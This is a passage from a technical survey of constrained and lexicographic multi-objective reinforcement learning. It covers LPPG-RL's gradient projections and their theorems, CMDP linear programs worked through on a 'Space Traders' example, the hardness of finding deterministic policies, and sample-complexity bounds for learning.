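LPA projects a gradient to protect the more important objectives one at a time, and a later projection can undo an earlier one. For example, the gradients could be g₁ = (1, 0, 0), g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and g₃ = (−1, −0.2, 1), in order of importance. Projecting g₃ to protect the first objective gives (0, −0.2, 1). Projecting this to protect the second gives (−0.096, −0.072, 1), which harms the first again. With Δ = 0, LPA would report that no suitable direction exists and stop, although (0, 0, 1) improves the third objective without changing the others, to a first approximation (own arithmetic).

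Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's projection algorithm, which cycles through the constraints and stores what each projection removed. In the example, it converges to (0, 0, 1). It is fast when there are few objectives. In a navigation task with one goal, a projection took 0.93 milliseconds on average, compared with 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver. With 50 goals, the times were almost equal, at 686 and 702 milliseconds.

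A second technique, called subproblem exploration, keeps the more important objectives from being neglected. Before each update, the agent draws a random number N between 1 and M, then improves objective N while protecting only the objectives ranked above it. If the only possible direction is zero, it lowers N by one and tries again. Every objective is therefore selected at times, and the agent never has to decide whether an objective is good enough.

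### What the LPPG-RL theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues states that the algorithm converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum. It assumes smooth objectives, critics that learn faster than the policy, and a step size of at most

2 · gᵢ·d / (Lᵢ · ‖d‖²)

for every objective i, where Lᵢ limits how fast that objective's gradient changes. The theorem does not restrict the transition probabilities.

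When the current gradient conflicts with a more important one, projection places d at exactly 90° to at least one protected gradient. Then gᵢ·d is zero, and so is the largest permitted step. The guarantee therefore allows movement only when there is no conflict and no projection is needed. LPA avoids this problem by using a smaller angle. LPPG-RL's proof also relies on a convergence result for a single objective, although the algorithm works on a randomly drawn objective at each update (own inference).

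Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on how much an update changes each objective:

α · gᵢ·d / (1 − γ) − 2γ · Cᵢ / (1 − γ)² · √(η / 2)

Here Cᵢ measures how much the new policy's actions differ in value from the old policy's, and η limits how far the policy moves. The second term is a possible loss, and its factor 2γ / (1 − γ)² is 19,800 when γ = 0.99, while the first term's factor 1 / (1 − γ) is only 100. If gᵢ·d is zero, only the possible loss remains (own arithmetic). The bound is approximate because the derivation drops the second-order part of the first term.

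### Navigation and a walking robot

Qiu and colleagues tested LPPG-RL, built on PPO, in a square map with a rectangular obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent had to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, in that order of priority. A second version had two goals with different priorities. The table shows average returns over ten seeds after a million steps. The best possible return is 100 for staying on the map and 0 for avoiding the obstacle.

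| Algorithm | One goal: map | Obstacle | Goal | Two goals: map | Obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only the full version of LPPG-RL completed every objective in both tasks, and it still did so when the priorities of the two goals were reversed. In the one-goal task, the other algorithms cut through the obstacle and reached the goal sooner. In the two-goal task, LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration favoured the less important goal. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to early training, when the agent has seen too little of the map to estimate the gradients of the more important objectives well.

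Under strict priority, however, LPPG-RL does not rank first on the reported averages. With one goal, it has the lowest return for staying on the map. With two goals, LPA has slightly higher returns for staying on the map and for the first goal. None of these gaps between LPPG-RL and LPA exceeds the spread between runs, and Qiu and colleagues attribute the points lost on the map to leftover exploration. But they base their verdict on whether each objective counts as completed, so a return of 96 out of 100 is good enough, which in effect means judging a strict-priority algorithm by thresholds (own inference).

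A second experiment used Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with 17 controls. Its objectives, in order of priority, were to stay upright, move forward and save effort. Over five seeds, LPPG-RL averaged 543 for staying upright, compared with 571 for ordinary PPO with default weights. LPPG-RL did better at moving forward (108 against 62) and used less effort (16 against 27). Most users would probably prefer the LPPG-RL robot, but PPO ranks higher when the averages are compared in strict priority order, because it stays upright longer.

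The navigation task had a random starting position but no random moves, except in one test that added noise to the state. LPA was the only one of these algorithms to use thresholds there, so its runs come closest to testing thresholds and randomness together, since a random start has the same effect as a random first transition (own inference). LPPG-RL has no thresholds and learns a randomised policy, although Qiu and colleagues also plot a deterministic version.

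## Treating the threshold as a constraint on the whole policy

A policy-gradient agent improves its policy in small steps and may stop before reaching the best one. A planner that has the transition probabilities can compute the best policy directly, with the user's threshold as a constraint on the whole policy. This problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which maximises one expected return while requiring others to reach fixed levels. In Space Traders, the planner looks for the shortest average time among all policies that complete at least 88% of their trips. If some policy reaches the threshold, this is the same problem as TLO under SER, apart from the final tie-break.

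### A linear program over visits

The standard method describes a policy by how often it uses each action. Let x(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s, with later uses discounted by γ, and let μ(s) be the probability that an episode starts in s. The planner solves

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r₂(s, a)

subject to three conditions:

- for every state s, Σ over a of x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ · Σ over s′, a′ of P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′);
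- Σ x(s, a) · r₁(s, a) ≥ T;
- no x(s, a) is negative.

The first condition makes the agent act in each state as often as it arrives there. The second is the user's threshold. Every line is linear in x, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly and quickly. The program has one variable for each state-action pair, so a grid of 100 squares with four moves per square needs 400 variables, even though the grid has about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies (own arithmetic).

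For Space Traders, with I, D and T for the three routes, the program is:

maximise −12·x(A,I) − 5.5·x(A,D) − 10·x(B,I) − 7.9·x(B,D)

- x(A,I) + x(A,D) + x(A,T) = 1
- x(B,I) + x(B,D) + x(B,T) = x(A,I) + 0.9·x(A,D) + 0.85·x(A,T)
- x(B,I) + 0.9·x(B,D) + 0.85·x(B,T) ≥ 0.88

The table compares its solution with the policy that TLQ learns (ID) and the intended policy (DI). None of the three policies uses Teleport from B.

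| Policy | x(A,I) | x(A,D) | x(A,T) | x(B,I) | x(B,D) | Chance of success | Minus average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −19.9 |
| DI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −14.5 |
| Solution | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | −11.2 |

To turn x back into a policy, the planner divides each x(s, a) by the total for its state. The agent leaves A by Teleport with probability 0.8 and by Indirect with probability 0.2, and always returns by Indirect. It completes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 88% of its trips and is 3.3 units faster than DI.

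No policy with a success rate of at least 0.88 does better. Let a policy's score be 90 times its success rate minus its average time. TI and II each score 68, and the other seven deterministic policies score at most 66.5. A randomised policy's score is an average of deterministic policies' scores, so it cannot exceed 68 either. A success rate of at least 0.88 contributes at least 90 × 0.88 = 79.2 to the score, so the average time must be at least 79.2 − 68 = 11.2 (own arithmetic).

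Vamplew and colleagues beat DI with a mixture that uses TI on 65% of trips and II on the rest. It completes about 90% of its trips and takes 13.2 units on average. The linear program finds the proportions at which the failure rate exactly equals the rate the user allows.

The program avoids TLQ's mistake because its second line counts how often the agent reaches B, and its third line applies the threshold once, to the total. It also chooses both legs together, so it can't get stuck at ID. With exact probabilities, its result does not depend on where a search begins.

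The randomised solution is also less sensitive to small changes in the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.88 to 0.89 adds 0.9 units of time. Under fixed actions, raising it from 0.9 to 0.901 forces a switch from DI to II, which adds 7.5 units (own arithmetic).

### Reasons to want fixed actions

Randomisation is a drawback for some users. A successful trip under the solution takes either 22 or 10 units, depending on the draw at A, whereas every successful trip under DI takes 16. A passenger who learns that the draw selected Teleport also knows that the chance of success is now 0.85, below the level the user asked for (own arithmetic).

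McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives further reasons to prefer deterministic policies. A self-driving car that changes lanes at random is hard to trust, and deterministic policies are easier to implement and help multiple agents coordinate.

A schedule can replace the random draw. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that, at the start of each episode, compares its average return so far with the threshold and then picks one of two fixed policies. In Deep Sea Treasure, alternating between the nearest and farthest treasures averages 62.5 treasure and 10 steps per episode. In Space Traders, four trips under TI followed by one under II average exactly 0.88 (own arithmetic). The schedule makes the agent predictable, but doesn't help a user who minds variation, because the trips still differ as much as before.

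With one threshold, the linear program always has an optimal solution in which the agent randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Each further threshold adds at most one more action (own derivation). In Space Traders, only the choice at A is random. The optimisation problem is easy when such randomisation is allowed but becomes hard when the policy must be deterministic.

### How hard the deterministic problem is

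Finding the best deterministic policy in a CMDP is NP-hard, a result McMahan credits to a 2000 paper by Feinberg. No known algorithm solves any NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The difficulty is clearer when the robot ends up at random on one of many roads instead of one of two. Driving fast on a road saves time but uses up some of the permitted failures, so the robot must choose where to drive fast. This is the knapsack problem, in which a traveller packs the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. If the robot may randomise, it can rank the roads by time saved per unit of risk, drive fast on the best ones, and use the remaining allowance by driving fast some of the time on the next. If its action on each road must be fixed, the next road may not fit within the allowance, and the best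 selection may be quite different (own arithmetic).

McMahan lists methods that find the exact answer but can take exponential time, including mixed-integer programs and guided searches. A mixed-integer program adds a yes-or-no variable for each action to the linear program.

McMahan's own algorithm gives up a little on the objective instead. It swaps the roles of the two quantities and asks for the lowest cost, here the chance of failure, at which the policy still delivers a required value, here minus the time. The agent carries this requirement along as a *demand* v. In state s, it chooses an action a together with a new demand v(s′) for every possible next state, such that

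r(s, a) + Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≥ v

Suppose the agent starts at A with a demand of −14.5. If it flies Direct, B's demand must satisfy −5.5 + 0.9 · v(B) ≥ −14.5, so v(B) can be as low as −10. Indirect from B takes exactly 10 units and never fails, so the total failure rate is 0.1. If the agent flies Indirect from A, B's demand must be at least −2.5. Only Teleport is that fast, and it fails 15% of the time. Teleport from A also fails 15% of the time. Direct is therefore the safest way to meet the demand, and the agent arrives at B with a demand of −10, so it returns by Indirect. Any faster demand pushes the failure rate above the permitted 0.12, so the planner returns DI (own arithmetic).

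Unlike the running total, the demand specifies what the plan made at A requires at B. It can differ between next states, so it can also assign fast driving to the right road.

Exact demands could take far too many values, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid. The resulting policy never exceeds the cost budget, and its value is within ε of the best deterministic policy's. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards of size at most r_max, the running time is of the order of

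H⁷ · S⁵ · A · r_max³ / ε³

The bound is polynomial, but doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128 (own arithmetic). A second version guarantees a fraction 1 − ε of the best value and handles large rewards better. It requires non-negative rewards, however, so it can't be used with Space Traders' time objective in its current form.

Both versions assume a finite problem with known transition probabilities. McMahan mentions extensions to random costs and to discounted problems without a final step. The policies are deterministic but may depend on the history, because the demand at a given state can differ from one history to another.

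The more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only one constraint of this kind. McMahan reports that finding any deterministic policy that meets two thresholds on expected returns is NP-hard. A linear program, by contrast, can handle a second threshold with one additional constraint.

Randomisation helps because the thresholds apply to averages. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead considers budgets that the running cost must not exceed at any point in any episode. Under these budgets, if a randomised solution exists, so does a deterministic one of equal value. With two such budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

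### Several ranked thresholds

A CMDP treats its constraints as equally important and has no solution if they cannot all hold, whereas TLO ranks them and always selects something. Tercan and Prabhu sketch a way to handle ranked thresholds using CMDPs. If all thresholds can hold at once, their order does not matter, and solving one CMDP is enough. Otherwise, the planner finds the largest k such that the k most important thresholds can hold together. It can add thresholds one at a time until the problem becomes infeasible, which means solving up to about K CMDPs for K objectives, or it can use a binary search.

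Suppose the Space Traders user adds a threshold of −10 on time and ranks low fuel use third. Each threshold can be met on its own, since II always succeeds and TT takes no time. They cannot both be met, because a success rate of 0.88 takes at least 11.2 units of time, so k is 1 (own arithmetic).

Tercan and Prabhu stop at finding k, but TLO also requires the planner to get as close as possible to the unmet time threshold before considering fuel. The planner must therefore minimise time subject to the success threshold, then minimise fuel among the policies that achieve that minimum time. Here only one policy achieves the minimum of 11.2 units, so fuel does not affect the choice.

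The extra step changes the outcome when there are ties. Suppose a delivery robot has four routes, and the user wants, in order of priority, at least 90% of parcels undamaged, at least 80% on time, and low energy use.

| Route | Share undamaged | Share on time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99 | 0.7 | 9 |
| Q | 0.98 | 0.7 | 5 |
| R | 0.58 | 0.7 | 2 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.4 | 1 |

No route delivers more than 70% of parcels on time, so k is again 1. The correct procedure fixes punctuality at 70% and then minimises energy. It chooses Q on 80% of trips and R on 20%, which leaves 90% of parcels undamaged and uses 4.4 energy on average. If the user insists on a fixed route, it chooses Q. Dropping the punctuality threshold and minimising energy would instead lead to S, which delivers only 40% on time. Maximising punctuality without then minimising energy can lead to P, which wastes energy.

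In general, let Jᵢ be the expected return on objective i. For each objective in turn, the planner computes

mᵢ = the highest Jᵢ among policies with Jⱼ ≥ min(Tⱼ, mⱼ) for every j < i

The last objective has no threshold, and the policy that maximizes it ranks first under the user's ordering. This procedure takes K linear programs and needs no separate search for k. It also still applies later thresholds after an earlier one has failed, which a search for k alone would not do (own derivation).

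The same procedure is correct for deterministic policies, but each step then requires solving one of the hard problems above. McMahan's approximation no longer applies from the third objective onwards.

### Learning: the average policy and the final one

All these solutions assume known probabilities. When an agent has to learn from samples, the guarantees weaken, and they differ in which policy they cover.

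Most learning algorithms for CMDPs are primal-dual. Like the Lagrangian method for strict priority, they alternate between improving a weighted sum of the objectives and adjusting the weights, but they use the user's threshold as the target. In Space Traders, the weight on success acts like a penalty for failed trips, so TI is best when the weight is just below 90 and II is best when it is just above. While the agent follows TI, its success rate is too low and the weight rises. Once it switches to II, its success rate is higher than necessary and the weight falls. The agent keeps switching and never follows the 80/20 mixture that solves the problem. Only its average over many iterations approaches that mixture (own arithmetic).

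*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual guarantees therefore apply to a *mixture policy*, which draws one of the stored policies at random. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, and any single one may violate the constraints badly. Practitioners normally keep only the last policy, which might be TI, with a success rate of 0.85.

Lu and colleagues instead prove a guarantee for the final policy. They add a small bonus for randomness (entropy) to the objective. For any weights, the best policy is then unique and changes smoothly as the weights change, so it no longer jumps from TI to II. A second small term keeps the weights steady. The final policy's return and constraint values are then each within a multiple of ε of what the user asked for.

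With both terms in place, the algorithm needs roughly 1/ε² policy updates if it solves the weighted problem almost completely before each change of weights, and roughly 1/ε^3.5 if it starts from a good initial policy and makes one policy update per change of weights. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of updates by 100 and about 3,200 respectively (own arithmetic, ignoring logarithmic factors). Several earlier guarantees for the final policy rely on the assumption that an episode can start in any state, which is false in Space Traders, where every episode starts at A. Lu and colleagues do not need this assumption.

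These figures count updates with exact values, so they do not give the number of episodes an agent needs. The proofs also assume that some policy exceeds every threshold by a positive margin (Slater's condition).

### How much data it takes to meet the threshold

Two other papers bound the number of samples needed, but for mixtures of policies. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) has the agent learn by playing whole episodes. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and solves the estimated problem by a primal-dual method. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Both papers distinguish a relaxed guarantee,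 under which the policy may miss a threshold by ε, from a strict one, under which it must meet every threshold. Both guarantees hold with high probability and put the return on the main objective within ε of the best.

| | Thresholds | Data needed, relaxed | Data needed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | one | S · A · H³ / ε² | S · A · H⁵ / (ε² ζ²) |
| Buckley and colleagues | d | d · S · A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) | d³ · S · A / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²) |

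The first row counts episodes and the second counts simulator samples, and both omit constants and logarithmic factors. The relaxed bound of Liu and colleagues matches the known minimum for problems with no constraint, so if a small violation is permitted, the threshold requires almost no extra data. But what counts as small depends on the problem. In Space Traders, an ε of 0.03 would allow a success rate of 0.85, the same as TI's.

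The Slater constant ζ in the strict bounds is the largest margin by which any policy can exceed the threshold. In Space Traders, the policy II always succeeds, so ζ is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, and the strict bound of Liu and colleagues is about 280 times the relaxed one. With a threshold of 0.99, ζ shrinks to 0.01 and the strict bound grows by a factor of 144 (own arithmetic).

A learner can meet the threshold strictly by aiming slightly higher than the user asked, so that estimation errors don't push the true value below the threshold. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) does the same for tasks that run indefinitely and are judged by average reward per step, and the amount of data it needs also grows as 1/(ε²ζ²). In Space Traders, aiming for 0.885 would add 0.45 units of time (own arithmetic).

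The extra step for ranked thresholds fixes an unmet objective at its best attainable level. No policy can exceed that level, so ζ is zero, the strict bounds become infinite, and the theorems that assume Slater's condition no longer apply. A learner could relax the level slightly. In the delivery example, this changes little: accepting 69% of parcels on time instead of 70% lowers energy use from 4.4 to about 4.3 (own arithmetic). *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) removes the condition when the constraints follow fixed probabilities. Over N episodes, both the loss on the main objective and the total violation grow roughly as √N, so the averages per episode tend to zero.

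### Violations while the agent is still learning

That result uses a stricter measure of violations than Liu and colleagues use for performance during learning. Suppose the agent repeatedly follows TI for four episodes and II for one. Each TI episode falls short of 0.88 by 0.03, and the II episode exceeds it by 0.12. The total violation is zero if surpluses can offset shortfalls, and 0.12 every five episodes if they cannot (own arithmetic). Liu and colleagues use the first measure. *Beyond Slater's Condition* bounds the second, under which an agent cannot make up for early failures by being extra careful later.

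*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) goes further by aiming to meet every constraint in every episode, with high probability. The agent must start with a policy known to satisfy the constraints with some margin. In Space Traders that would be II, if the user can vouch for its safety. Even a "hard" constraint here limits only the expected cost of the policy used in each episode, so a trip may still fail as long as its policy fails rarely enough. The criterion is SER applied to each policy in turn, which rules out alternating between TI and II.

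None of these learning results delivers the intended deterministic policy. An agent could estimate the transition probabilities and pass them to an exact planner that chooses one fixed action per state. In Space Traders, the planner would return DI once the estimates put Direct's success rate from A above 0.88 and Teleport's below it (own arithmetic). Local decision-making would then no longer cause errors, but noise in the estimates still could when a success rate is close to the threshold.
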